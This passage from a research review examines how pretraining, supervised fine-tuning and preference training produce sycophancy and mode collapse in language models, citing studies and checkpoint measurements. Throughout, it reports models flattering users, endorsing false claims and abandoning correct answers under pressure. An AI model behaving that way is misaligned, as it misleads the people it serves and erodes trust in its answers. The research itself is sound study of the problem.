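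Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the features that best predicted which answer was preferred, though it did not always rank first. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be preferred. No single feature changed that probability by more than about 6 percentage points.

Even 6 points can matter after strong optimisation. An answer with such a feature would win about 56% of comparisons with an otherwise identical answer, which corresponds to a reward difference of 0.24. Under the odds rule, that difference multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.6 when β is 0.5 and by 11 when β is 0.1.

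However, when a user makes a false claim, an answer that corrects it differs from one that endorses it in truthfulness as well as agreement, and the same raters rewarded truthfulness. The regression also includes prompts on which the user is right. It therefore measures a general preference for agreement, and does not establish whether raters prefer agreement to correction when the user is wrong, as the theory requires.

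### Persuasive falsehoods against corrections

A second experiment by Sharma and colleagues tests that bias more directly. They collected 266 misconceptions and sorted them into eight difficulty levels by how likely Claude 2 thought each was to be true. In each prompt, a user stated a misconception and asked for a comment. The sycophantic reply was the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts to agree convincingly. The team compared it with a bare correction and a correction that explained the error.

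The preference model behind Claude 2 scored the sycophantic reply above the bare correction for 95% of the misconceptions. Much of this may be because the sycophantic reply made a polished argument while the correction gave no reasons. Corrections that included an explanation usually scored higher than the sycophantic reply, but for the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic reply still scored higher 45% of the time.

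Five crowd-workers without internet access also compared each sycophantic reply with a correction that included an explanation. They tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. When they chose the sycophantic reply, they seem to have been fooled by it rather than flattered, since they were not the users who had stated the beliefs. If so, expert raters or fact-checking tools would help more than adding more unaided raters.

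### Reward gaps in public models

Shapira and colleagues measured the reward gap directly, using prompts from Sharma and colleagues' test set in which a user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first one. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers when instructed to support the user's position and 64 when instructed to put accuracy first. Public reward models with about 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters, trained on human comparisons, then scored all 128 answers.

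In this comparison, agreement outscored correction on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. The challenge "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" produced slightly more of these cases than a tentative suggestion did. Correction scored higher on most prompts, which suggests that human-trained reward models usually reward the truth but fail to on a large minority of questions, rather than favoring agreement in general.

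The measurement has two weaknesses. The two instructions may have produced answers that differ in style as well as content, and Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that part of the gap may reflect a reward model's preference for one style. Commercial developers often use much larger, private reward models, which may make fewer or different errors.

### Optimising against these rewards

In the same paper, Shapira and colleagues tested whether the gaps also predict how best-of-N selection changes ordinary answers, written without an instruction to agree or correct. They divided the prompts by the sign of the gap, measured on a different model's answers, and then applied the selection to an SFT model's answers. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and fell on the others. This confirms that the gap carries over from one model's answers to another's, but the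 experiment involved no training.

They also found that the version trained by RLHF was more sycophantic than the SFT model over the full set of prompts. This can happen even if the reward favours correction on most prompts, because a minority of prompts where it strongly favours sycophancy can outweigh the rest.

Sharma and colleagues found mixed effects when they optimised against Claude 2's preference model. Selecting the best of up to 32 answers made a model less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. But during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, the poem error became more common, as did feedback slanted towards the user's tastes. The two procedures used different starting models and prompts, and Sharma and colleagues do not establish why the results differed.

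In a harder test, a model instructed to be sycophantic wrote 4,096 answers to each misconception. For the hardest misconceptions, Claude 2's preference model selected a sycophantic answer about 75% of the time. A selector that always preferred truthful answers still returned a sycophantic one about 25% of the time, presumably because it had few or no truthful answers to choose from. On roughly half of these misconceptions, then, the preference model apparently scored a sycophantic answer above every truthful one available.

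Some of Claude 2's sycophancy was already present when reinforcement learning began, so Sharma and colleagues conclude that pretraining and SFT probably contributed. They add that a preference model that strongly penalised sycophancy should have trained it out, which did not happen. On that evidence, the preference model failed to remove the existing sycophancy and made some forms of it worse. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* likewise notes that researchers usually attribute sycophancy to preference-based training, although early measurements had found it in pretrained models.

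### A preference for familiar text

Raters can also reduce variety without favouring the user's side. In theory, two answers with equal rewards keep their starting ratio, so training should not narrow the choice between equally good jokes. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters do not reward equally good answers equally, because people like text that is familiar and easy to predict. They call this typicality bias and write the reward, leaving out a noise term, as

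r(y) = true quality of y + α log π₀(y)

Here π₀(y) is the probability of the answer under a base model, a proxy for how typical the text is, and α is the strength of the bias. Putting this reward into the formula for the optimum raises the starting probabilities to the power 1 + α/β. Any positive α therefore makes common answers more common, even when all answers have the same true quality.

To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rate each answer for correctness and overall helpfulness. They selected 6,874 pairs of answers with equal correctness ratings and tested whether the more typical answer got the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate was 0.57 ± 0.07 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 ± 0.07 with GLM 4.5. Under the Bradley–Terry model, an α of 0.57 means that raters choose an answer about 64% of the time when its tokens are typically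 2.7 times as probable as the other answer's.

How much variety typicality bias removes depends on the length of the answer. Zhang and colleagues estimated α from the average log probability per token, but their formula uses the log probability of the whole answer. The two are the same for a one-token answer, so with β = 0.1 the exponent is 6.7, and two equally good answers with probabilities of 60% and 40% move to about 94% and 6%. For 100-token answers, the average is a hundredth of the total, so the exponent is only about 1.06 and the probabilities move to about 61% and 39%. By this arithmetic, typicality bias could better explain why a model keeps giving the same one-word answer than why its long stories are alike.

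Some of the estimated bias may also be a reasonable preference for quality. Answers matched on correctness can still differ in clarity, and a base model may give clear, well-formed text a higher probability. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) accepts the finding and points out that collecting more preference data would not remove the bias. Its own experiments, which concern SFT, show that training does not always narrow a model's outputs, which can end up more varied than the target, depending on the model and the dataset.

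### What users reward

Crowd-workers' preferences may differ from users'. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, criticise sycophancy research for not evaluating how people perceive sycophantic answers. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) provide some of the missing evidence in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, a study published in *Science* that measures social sycophancy in 11 assistants and tests how people respond to it.

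The main result is that the assistants affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans", where the 49% is a difference in percentage points. The preprint of the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives the counts for each model. On 3,027 requests for personal advice, the human replies approved of the user's action in 39% of the cases where they took a clear position. The assistants' rates ranged from 77% to 94% and averaged about 87%, which is about 48 points higher and more than twice the human rate.

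The figure of 49 matches the average of the results on three datasets (48, 51 and 47), although the paper does not explain the calculation. Only the 48 is an ordinary comparison with people. The 51% comes from 2,000 Reddit posts that Cheng and colleagues chose because the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong, so the human rate is zero by construction. The 47% is the assistants' average rate of approval for statements about harmful or dishonest acts, with no human rate for comparison. Their approval rates ranged from 22% for Qwen2.5-7B to 71% for DeepSeek-V3.

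The rates for advice also exclude replies that were neutral or approved only by implication, which removed 69% of the human replies and between 57% and 86% of each assistant's. When all replies are counted, people openly approved in about 12% of cases, GPT-5 in 39% and Mistral-7B in 11%. People openly disapproved in 19% of cases, and the assistants in 2 to 7%. For some models, then, the gap arises mainly because they criticise less often than people do. The tests ran from March to August 2025, so they don't cover the current leading models.

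Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined they had written a Reddit post whose writer the community had judged to be wrong, and read a reply that either approved or disapproved. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives over eight turns with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat their actions as either justified or unjustified. The table gives the effect of approval relative to disapproval.

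| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair the conflict | Rated quality of the response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +62% | −28% | +9% |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +43% | −21% | +15% |
| Own dispute, live chat | 800 | +25% | −10% | +9% |

Participants also wrote a letter to the other person in the dispute. Among those who had received disapproval, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approval. Labelling a reply as AI-written made people trust it less but did not significantly reduce its effect on their judgment.

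Approval also increased trust. In the live chats, participants rated the approving model about 8% higher for competence and 9% higher for integrity, and they were 13% more willing to use it again. Few seemed to notice the bias. In their written comments, 7% of those who talked to the approving model called it objective or unbiased, compared with 8% in the other group.

Users in the live chats rated the approving model 0.46 points higher in quality than the disapproving one on a seven-point scale. If ratings are roughly normal, the confidence interval suggests that a random user of the approving model would give a higher rating than a random user of the disapproving one about 59% of the time. In theory, strong optimisation for a preference of that size could change a model's behaviour substantially. Developers who trained on such ratings would risk rewarding approval, a danger that became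 public when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in 2025.

But the experiments compared approving replies only with disapproving ones, not with neutral ones. Cheng and colleagues also chose ambiguous conflicts for the live chats, so the model may have been wrong to disapprove of some participants. People may like a balanced answer as much as an approving one, in which case the ratings would give a developer no reason to reward flattery.

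The study also cannot show how training produced the behaviour of the 11 assistants. Cheng and colleagues tested finished products, not the base models or SFT checkpoints behind them, and did not examine any developer's preference data. They write that optimisation for user satisfaction "has likely already shifted" models towards appeasement. Their results make this plausible, but the models could also have learned this behaviour by imitating supportive example answers during SFT.

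### Rating answers to one's own prompts

If Shapira and colleagues are right about people who rate answers to their own prompts, feedback from users should be more biased than comparisons by contractors. The available studies offer only indirect evidence. Crowd-workers for HH-RLHF compared answers in their own conversations, while those in the misconception experiment judged answers to prompts they had not written. Both groups rewarded agreement to some extent, but their tasks were too different to compare how much.

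Cheng and colleagues' experiments come somewhat closer to testing the conjecture that personal involvement increases the reward for approval. If it did, rated quality should have risen most when participants discussed their own disputes. It rose by 9% for those, and by 9% and 15% for imagined disputes. This does not support the conjecture, but the test is weak because the disputes also differed in other ways. The imagined ones involved one written reply and a writer whom others had judged to be wrong, while the real ones involved a long chat and no agreed verdict. A direct test would ask both the people who wrote a set of prompts and a group of strangers to judge the same pairs of answers.

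## Sycophancy measured before and after each training stage

To find out which part of training made an assistant sycophantic, researchers give the same test to checkpoints from before and after each stage. Tests of the finished assistant alone can't identify the stage, so this work is possible only when developers release the checkpoints.

Early comparisons conflicted. In 2022 Perez and colleagues at Anthropic found that large pretrained models already tended to agree with a user's stated opinion, and that RLHF neither added to this tendency nor removed it. Wei and colleagues (2023) found the same tendency in base versions of Google's PaLM with at least 62 billion parameters. It grew with model size, and instruction tuning increased it further. In 2023 the blogger nostalgebraist repeated one of the 2022 tests, on opinions about language-processing research, with OpenAI's models. The base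 models showed little or no sycophancy, and only the later instruction-tuned models clearly sided with the user. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* reviews this dispute and attributes part of it to differences in measurement.

### Three tests on three open models

Yang and colleagues followed SmolLM3 3B from Hugging Face, Olmo 3 7B Instruct and Tülu 3 8B through training. The preference stage used DPO for Olmo 3 and Tülu 3, and APO, a variant of DPO, for SmolLM3. They ran three tests on each checkpoint.

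SycEval, which Fanous and colleagues published in 2025, measures sycophancy on factual questions. Yang and colleagues ran it with 500 grade-school mathematics problems and 500 medical questions. When the tested model answered correctly, GPT-5.5 generated a wrong answer with fabricated support and presented it in four increasingly elaborate forms. Each form appeared once as a reply to the model's answer and once as a note before the question in a new prompt. The score is the share of these attempts that turned a right answer into a wrong one, so it combines capitulation to the replies with deference to the notes.

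The opinion test uses the 2022 question sets by Perez and colleagues on philosophy, politics and language-processing research. The score is how often the model agrees with the user, so 50% is neutral.

ELEPHANT, by Cheng and colleagues, measures social sycophancy. The score in the table averages four rates: how often the model validates people who ask for advice, avoids giving them direct guidance, validates Reddit users whom the community judged to be in the wrong, and accepts a doubtful assumption in a user's statement.

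| Test | Model | Base | After SFT | After preference stage | Finished model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| SycEval | Olmo 3 | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Opinions | SmolLM3 | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| Opinions | Olmo 3 | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Opinions | Tülu 3 | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
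| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| ELEPHANT | Olmo 3 | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

The preference stage raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. Yang and colleagues conclude that preference training is probably not the main cause of sycophancy.

They found that SFT checkpoints already had at least 92% of the score after that stage, but this figure includes whatever sycophancy the base model already had, so it does not show that SFT created most of it. On SycEval, all three base models scored higher than their SFT versions. Social sycophancy is more consistent with SFT being the main source, since it rose by 27 to 35 points between the base and SFT checkpoints. SmolLM3's agreement with opinions rose to 96% before SFT, during an extra stage of training on written-out reasoning.

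The ratio also doesn't account for the opinion test's neutral point of 50%. Tülu 3's agreement above 50% after SFT was 83% as large as it was after DPO. For Olmo 3, the excess after SFT was only 68% as large as in the finished model.

Most of Olmo 3's remaining increase came after the preference stage. Its opinion score rose from 81.8% to 93.5% during RLVR, the largest increase after SFT in any of the nine comparisons. On political questions, it rose from 75% to 93%. Yang and colleagues count RLVR separately from preference training, but part of the reward at this stage came from Qwen3 32B's grades for chat replies, so an AI judge's preferences may have caused the increase. Repeating the stage without the general chat prompts would test this.

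### What the averages conceal

At the preference stage, Olmo 3 became more sycophantic on all three tests, Tülu 3 on one and SmolLM3 on none. An average over the nine comparisons is therefore little help in predicting how a particular set of preference data will affect sycophancy.

The ELEPHANT average also hides changes that partly cancel out. On the Reddit posts whose writers the community had blamed, DPO raised Olmo 3's rate of validation from 74% to 88% and its rate of avoiding direct advice from 66% to 84%, but lowered its rate of accepting the writer's framing from 88% to 71%. Of these three measures, the score in the table includes only validation. DPO also made Tülu 3 less direct on these posts, by 16 points, while its validation rate fell by about 5 points.

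SFT had moved the models much further from human behaviour. People who answered the advice questions validated the writer in 19% of replies, base models in 22 to 30%, and models after SFT in 65 to 84%. The base models' rates are uncertain because many of their replies were incoherent. When Yang and colleagues kept only coherent and relevant replies, these rates rose to between 37% and 47%, still well below the rates after SFT.

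SycEval also measures how often a model abandons a wrong answer when the user supplies the right one. On the mathematics problems, Tülu 3's base model changed wrong answers in 67% of attempts and right ones in 55%. The finished model changed wrong answers almost as often, in 62% of attempts, but right ones in only 25%. Olmo 3's base model changed wrong answers in 72% of attempts and right ones in 77%, and these rates fell to 38% and 61% in the finished model. The wrong answers probably come from harder problems, so the rates for wrong and right answers are not strictly comparable. Even so, a model's sycophancy score can fall while the model becomes less likely to accept corrections.

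### Sycophancy in the training data

Yang and colleagues also looked for the source of sycophancy in the training data. They ran each finished model on pairs of answers that differed only in whether they agreed with the user, and averaged the differences in the network's internal activity to get a direction. They then scored samples of training text by how far the activity each one produced lay along this direction, with zero set to the average for that model's training data.

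SFT and preference data had the same average sycophancy score in SmolLM3 (0.025). Preference data scored higher in Olmo 3 (0.066 against 0.052), and SFT data scored higher in Tülu 3 (0.014 against 0.001). But the models were trained on 7 to 43 times as many SFT examples as preference pairs, and the four highest-scoring datasets in each family were all for SFT. Yang and colleagues infer that SFT exposes a model to more sycophancy overall.

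Preference optimisation learns from the contrast between two answers, so total exposure is a poor measure of what it teaches. In all three families, the preferred answers scored higher on average than the rejected ones, so the pairs favoured movement along the direction. Even a small dataset could have a large effect if the contrast is consistent.

It is also unclear how closely the direction corresponds to sycophancy. The highest-scoring dataset for Olmo 3 consists of mathematics word problems, and Yang and colleagues note that high-scoring texts often contain named people and cheerful words such as "pleased" and "glad". When they added the direction to the models' activity, SmolLM3 and Tülu 3 gave much more sycophantic replies to 20 test prompts, but Olmo 3's replies barely changed. They describe the scores as suggestive and do not claim that the high-scoring datasets caused the behaviour.

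### Gap, push and flip

*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* measures how strongly a claim pulls a model separately from how firm the model's answer is. It covers 13 checkpoints from five lineages: OLMo 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Tülu 3 8B (which shares its base model with Llama 3.1), Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. The tests use multiple-choice questions from four datasets. The researchers read the probability of each option directly from the network, so they don't need a judge model.

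The *gap* is the log-probability of the model's own answer minus the log-probability of the option the user suggests. The *push* is how much the suggestion reduces this gap. A *flip* occurs when the model switches to the suggested option, which requires a push at least as large as the original gap.

Suppose a model gives the correct option C a probability of 60% and the wrong option B 20%, a gap of log(60/20), or about 1.10. The user writes "I think the answer is B", and the probabilities become 35% for C and 45% for B. The gap is now log(35/45), or about −0.25, so the claim has pushed it down by 1.35 and flipped the answer. Now suppose that post-training raises the initial probability of C to 97% and lowers that of B to 1%, a gap of 4.57. The same push of 1.35 still leaves C about 25 times as likely as B, so the post-trained model keeps its answer even though the claim moved the gap just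 as far.

Post-training made the models much firmer, multiplying the typical gap between a model's first and second choices by 2 to 20, depending on the model and dataset. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, rose by at most 3 percentage points between each base model and its finished version, so the extra firmness also makes wrong answers harder to correct.

### Deference begins in pretraining

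The researchers attributed the suggested answer to different people, such as a professor, the user or a stranger who "gets these things wrong almost every time", and varied how confidently each person stated it. Every base model responded more strongly to some of these sources than to others, and its finished versions nearly always kept the same order. Across ten comparisons between pairs of suggestions, five lineages and four datasets, the same suggestion had the larger effect on the base and finished models in 196 of 200 cases. Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) likewise found a direction for sycophancy early in Olmo 3's pretraining.

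Some of this apparent deference is only a response to seeing a letter. The sentence "One of the listed options is B" endorses nothing, yet it had half to all of the effect of a professor's statement that the answer is B. In the base models, a professor's or the user's opinion added only about one unit of log odds to that effect, multiplying the odds of the suggested answer by about 2.7. After post-training, it added two to four units in OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, multiplying the odds by 7 to 55. The added effect stayed roughly the same in Llama 3.1 and Tülu 3. Pretraining is therefore enough to produce deference, but some post-training recipes strengthen it considerably.

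### Capitulation appears after post-training

The results differed when the objection came after the model had answered. The researchers first replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", which gives neither a reason nor another answer, and then grouped the results by how firmly the model had held its answer. On MMLU, the Llama 3.1 and Mistral base models abandoned no more than 20% of their correct answers in any group. The Qwen2.5 base model abandoned more than 20% only among answers it held less firmly. All three models kept nearly all their firmest answers.

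*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* reports that the finished models abandoned more than half of their least firm correct answers and between 6% and 52% of their firmest, and therefore describes capitulation as a product of post-training. Tülu 3 gave up the most answers after SFT and fewer after DPO. OLMo 2 gave up more at each successive stage, from SFT through DPO to the finished model. Its base model stopped answering with a letter in the second turn, so the paper has no starting rate for OLMo 2.

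Models changed their answers more often when the user named an alternative. Placed before the question, "I think the answer is B" changed 12 to 52% of correct answers, depending on the post-trained checkpoint. As a reply to the model's answer, the same sentence changed 61 to 100%. OLMo 2 changed even its most confident answers every time, at each stage after pretraining. A model that treated the user's opinion as evidence should change its less confident answers more readily. Qwen2.5 Instruct changed nearly all of its least confident answers but only about a quarter of its most confident ones, a smaller share than its base model did. This suggests that post-training does not necessarily make a model yield regardless of its confidence.

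### Other comparisons of base and finished models

Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, tested base and instruction-tuned versions of five models and found much less deference in the base versions. Four of the five models also appear in the study of gaps and pushes. The researchers used seven kinds of misleading cue, including a user's suggestion, an irrelevant argument, worked examples with wrong answers and a forged earlier answer from the assistant. Four of the five base models switched to the suggested wrong answer 0.2 to 4% as often as their instruction-tuned versions. For OLMo 2, the only model tested at every stage, the rate rose from 5.3% in the base model to 57.7% after SFT.

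Qwen2.5 was the exception, with a base model that yielded more often than the finished version. Its developers had used instruction-tuned models to filter and write some of the pretraining data. Gupta and colleagues suggest that this may have contributed, though they cannot test it with their comparison.

The near-zero rates in the other base models may be partly due to trouble with the prompt format. Gupta and colleagues counted only cases in which a model first answered correctly and then either kept that answer or switched to the suggested one. This left 3,173 cases for the Llama 3.1 base model and 12,686 for its finished version, although the study of gaps and pushes found the two almost equally accurate on MMLU (64% and 67%). On one set of questions, four different base models each kept exactly 81 correct answers and never switched. A model that chose the same letter for every question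 would produce this pattern and appear immune to any cue.

The results for finished models don't depend on this problem. A forged earlier answer from the assistant misled OLMo 2 about 99% of the time. OLMo 2 also dropped its own answers whenever a user named another option in reply, so it may just follow the most recent answer in the conversation. Gupta and colleagues found a separate direction inside the finished models for each kind of cue. Subtracting the relevant direction restored the correct answer in 7 to 20% of cases where a cue had misled the model. The directions for a user's suggestion and a forged earlier answer differed in all five model families, which is further evidence against treating sycophancy as a single trait.

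In a larger comparison, *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models* (De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans, 2026) tested 56 models with 0.3 billion to 32 billion parameters and found that instruction tuning usually makes models more robust. Each question had one true and one false option, and 13 kinds of added text applied social pressure or served as controls. Across all models, an appeal to an expert changed 55% of correct answers. A user's opinion changed 17% when the user was very unsure and 47% when the user was very sure. Text that gave the user's role, such as "professor" or "child", without endorsing an answer changed fewer than 1%.

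De Marez and colleagues found that, on identical questions, base models changed 23.3% of their answers under pressure and their instruction-tuned versions changed 16.3%. The rate fell mainly because the tuned models started with a stronger preference for the truth. Relative to the spread of each model's own preferences, pressure shifted the preferences of both groups about equally. Instruction tuning reduced the worst-case rate in 17 of 23 matched pairs, and five of the six exceptions were small models, with 4 billion parameters or fewer. For most models, the study compared only the base and finished versions, so these results don't separate the effects of SFT from those of preference training.

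*Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) probed finished versions of Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 for sycophancy. The strongest signals were in a small number of attention heads, the components that move information between words, mostly in the middle layers. The study also tested base models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, which abandoned their answers about half the time after a bare challenge, according to *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*. The 7- and 8-billion-parameter base models abandoned theirs far less often, though differences in model size or prompt format could explain the gap.

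### Why the results for base models differ

Yang and colleagues found that base models changed 59 to 78% of their correct answers under pressure, which seems to conflict with the finding that base models largely keep their answers. But Yang and colleagues used SycEval rebuttals, which all name a wrong answer and half of which add an invented argument or citation, while the other study's bare challenge does neither. When the user in that study named an alternative in the second turn, the Llama 3.1 base model switched about half the time, however firmly it had held its answer. Yang and colleagues recorded 59% for the same model, so the two studies partly agree when their objections are more alike.

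Half of the SycEval attempts also put the false claim before the question. These attempts measure deference, which both studies find in base models. A score that combines them with the other half can't show that a base model capitulates in conversation.

The format of the conversation may also raise the base models' scores. Post-trained checkpoints received the rebuttal as an ordinary chat message, while base models received a transcript ending with "Revised Answer:", which a model that continues text could reasonably treat as a sign that the next answer should be different. Yang and colleagues also let the models write freely and used another model to grade their answers, whereas the other study measured the probabilities of fixed options. Free text is closer to ordinary use, but it makes the comparison with base models less reliable because they often write incoherent replies or invent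 further questions, which Yang and colleagues filtered out.

The studies agree more closely about the preference stage. Both found that capitulation in Tülu 3 fell after DPO, as did Blank and colleagues. Capitulation rose after DPO in OLMo 2 and Olmo 3. For Olmo 3, Yang and colleagues found an increase of 3 points on SycEval, and Blank and colleagues found an increase of 20 points on their multiple-choice test. The increase on SycEval may have been smaller because its elaborate rebuttals already succeeded in about 60% of attempts after SFT, which left less room for an increase.

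### Larger models, human preferences and reasoning

Most of these comparisons use models with 3 billion to 8 billion parameters. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* includes a check on models with up to 72 billion. Larger base models were only slightly firmer than smaller ones, and suggestions moved them about as far. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model was less firm than the finished 7-billion-parameter version. The check covers firmness and deference, so it doesn't show whether capitulation follows the same pattern in large models.

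AI models made or judged most of the preference pairs behind the stage-by-stage results. The three model families that Yang and colleagues studied are also less independent than they appear. Judging by the names of SmolLM3's two preference datasets, one comes from Tülu 3's mixture and the other pairs answers from Qwen3 32B with answers from Qwen3 0.6B, as much of Olmo 3's data does. In a preliminary check, Yang and colleagues scored a public set of human preferences and found a lower average than for the SFT or preference data of any of the three models. However, that average does not show whether people preferred the more sycophantic answer in each pair. A small effect from the preference stage in these models is therefore weak evidence about RLHF on human ratings.

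Few of the tests let a model reason before it answered. Yang and colleagues switched off SmolLM3's reasoning mode, and the multiple-choice studies mostly recorded a single answer letter. Reasoning could help a model detect that an objection contains no argument, or it could help the model construct a justification for agreeing. In a small pilot with written-out reasoning, Gupta and colleagues found that the internal direction for following a cue was much weaker than the one in direct answers and had little in common with it.

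## Variety of outputs measured before and after each training stage

Researchers have also compared checkpoints to find which training stage reduces the variety of a model's outputs. The best-known example of this loss turned out to involve a method other than RLHF, though many people had initially blamed RLHF, as they had for sycophancy.

In November 2022, janus, a pseudonymous researcher at the company Conjecture, published *Mysteries of mode collapse*, a collection of observations about OpenAI's text-davinci-002. When janus asked this model "Are bugs real?", it almost always replied that the question had no single answer, and many words in that reply had a probability above 99%. The base model, davinci, continued the same prompt in many different ways. When prompted for a random integer between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with slightly more on 42, while text-davinci-002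 gave 97 a much higher probability than other numbers.

Raising the temperature, a sampling setting that flattens the model's probabilities, did not bring the variety back. The answers hardly changed at a temperature of 1.4, and at 1.9 they followed the usual template until they broke down into nonsense. If training had only sharpened the base model's probabilities, a higher temperature should have restored the variety.

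The post's original title blamed RLHF, but janus later learned that OpenAI had not used RLHF to train text-davinci-002. A comment on the correction, *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, cites OpenAI's model index, which describes the model as fine-tuned on human demonstrations and on model outputs that raters had given the top score of 7. This is SFT, with human preferences used only to select examples. A reply to janus, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, reports more collapse in this model than in one trained with RLHF. RLHF may still have contributed indirectly. Another commenter quotes Jan Leike of OpenAI as saying that the selected outputs came mostly from previously trained models. SFT would have copied any narrow habits those models had.

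### Supervised fine-tuning against RLHF

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) compared SFT with RLHF in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. They used versions of Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA trained to summarise Reddit posts or follow instructions. The reward models were trained on human comparisons, so the results are evidence about RLHF with human ratings, which can't be tested with the Olmo 3 checkpoints. For each of 500 prompts, they sampled 16 outputs and measured differences in wording, meaning and logical content.

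RLHF substantially reduced the variety of outputs for a given prompt. On some measures, outputs for different prompts also became more alike, which suggests that the models write in a similar style whatever the question. But RLHF models performed better than SFT models on unfamiliar inputs, such as news articles for a model trained on Reddit posts. Kirk and colleagues therefore describe a trade-off between generalisation and variety.

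*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* summarises the same study as finding that RLHF reduced variety for summaries but made no meaningful difference for instruction following. The SFT data may explain the difference. The summarisation models learned from summaries that accompanied the Reddit posts, while the instruction models learned from answers by text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF. SFT on those answers may have removed much of the variety before the study's own RLHF began. The study compares SFT with RLHF, so it doesn't show how much variety SFT removed from the base model.

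Later studies attributed the loss of variety to different stages. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* distinguishes the spread of a model's next-token predictions from the variety of its whole outputs, and finds that SFT and reward-based training affect them differently. Other researchers found that variety fell most at DPO for stories and at SFT for reasoning. Few of these studies separated the effects of the training method from those of the data.

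### Thirteen checkpoints of Olmo 3

Karouzos and colleagues tested 13 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on 15 tasks, including summarisation, mathematics, coding, stories and questions about contested values. The checkpoints were the base model, three each of Think and Instruct, and six called RL-Zero, which were trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model, without SFT or DPO. The researchers removed Think's written-out reasoning before measuring variety, so the results cover only final answers.

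Their main measure is semantic distance. A separate network converts each answer into a vector (a list of numbers), and texts with similar meanings get vectors that are close together. The distance between two answers is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their vectors, and the score is the average distance over all 120 pairs among 16 answers. A score of 0 means all the answers have the same vector.

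The effective number of modes estimates how many completely different answers would produce the same spread. To calculate it, the researchers divide the matrix of cosine similarities between all 16 answers by 16, find its eigenvalues and take the exponential of their entropy. Eight copies of one answer and eight of an unrelated one give exactly 2 modes and an average distance of 0.53. Fifteen copies and one unrelated answer give about 1.3 modes and an average distance of 0.125. Both measures use the same vectors, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. The study also counts distinct word sequences and uses a classifier to detect contradictions between answers.

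The table gives the change in semantic distance at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's distance averaged over the 15 tasks.

| Models | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Olmo 3 Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7 | 93% |

The average distance fell from 0.32 in the base model to 0.12 in Think and 0.11 in Instruct, and the effective number of modes fell from about 3.4 to 1.8. Karouzos and colleagues sampled every model at a temperature of 0.6, although the base model's recommended setting is 1.0. The lower setting reduced the base model's distance by only 11%, so temperature alone cannot explain the drop.

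For some tasks, counting distinct word sequences would have led to the opposite conclusion. On story prompts, Think's stories became more similar in meaning after training (semantic distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20), even though their wording became more varied (the distinct-sequence score rose from 0.23 to 0.80).

Think's SFT data consisted of reasoning and answers written by two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Instruct's SFT data was a broader mixture that included answers from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. Instruct's SFT also started from Think's SFT checkpoint, so the first round of SFT reduced variety to 38% of the base level and the second raised it to 62%. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the increase to the broader data, though they note that retraining a collapsed model may also have an effect.

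DPO then removed far more variety from Instruct than from Think. Only Instruct's preference data included the GPT-judged pairs and multi-turn conversations, but Karouzos and colleagues think it mattered more that Think had little variety left to lose after SFT. Results for TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, fit this explanation. Think lost 66 points at SFT and 13 at DPO, while Instruct lost 8 at SFT and 48 at DPO.

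DPO does not always reduce the variety of a model's outputs. On grade-school mathematics, it raised Instruct's variety by 21 points, and reinforcement learning then lowered it by 37. During reinforcement learning, the average distance among correct answers fell from 0.137 to 0.074, so removing mistakes does not explain most of the loss. Across all tasks, reinforcement learning slightly increased variety in Think and slightly reduced it in Instruct, although both used the same method without a KL penalty.

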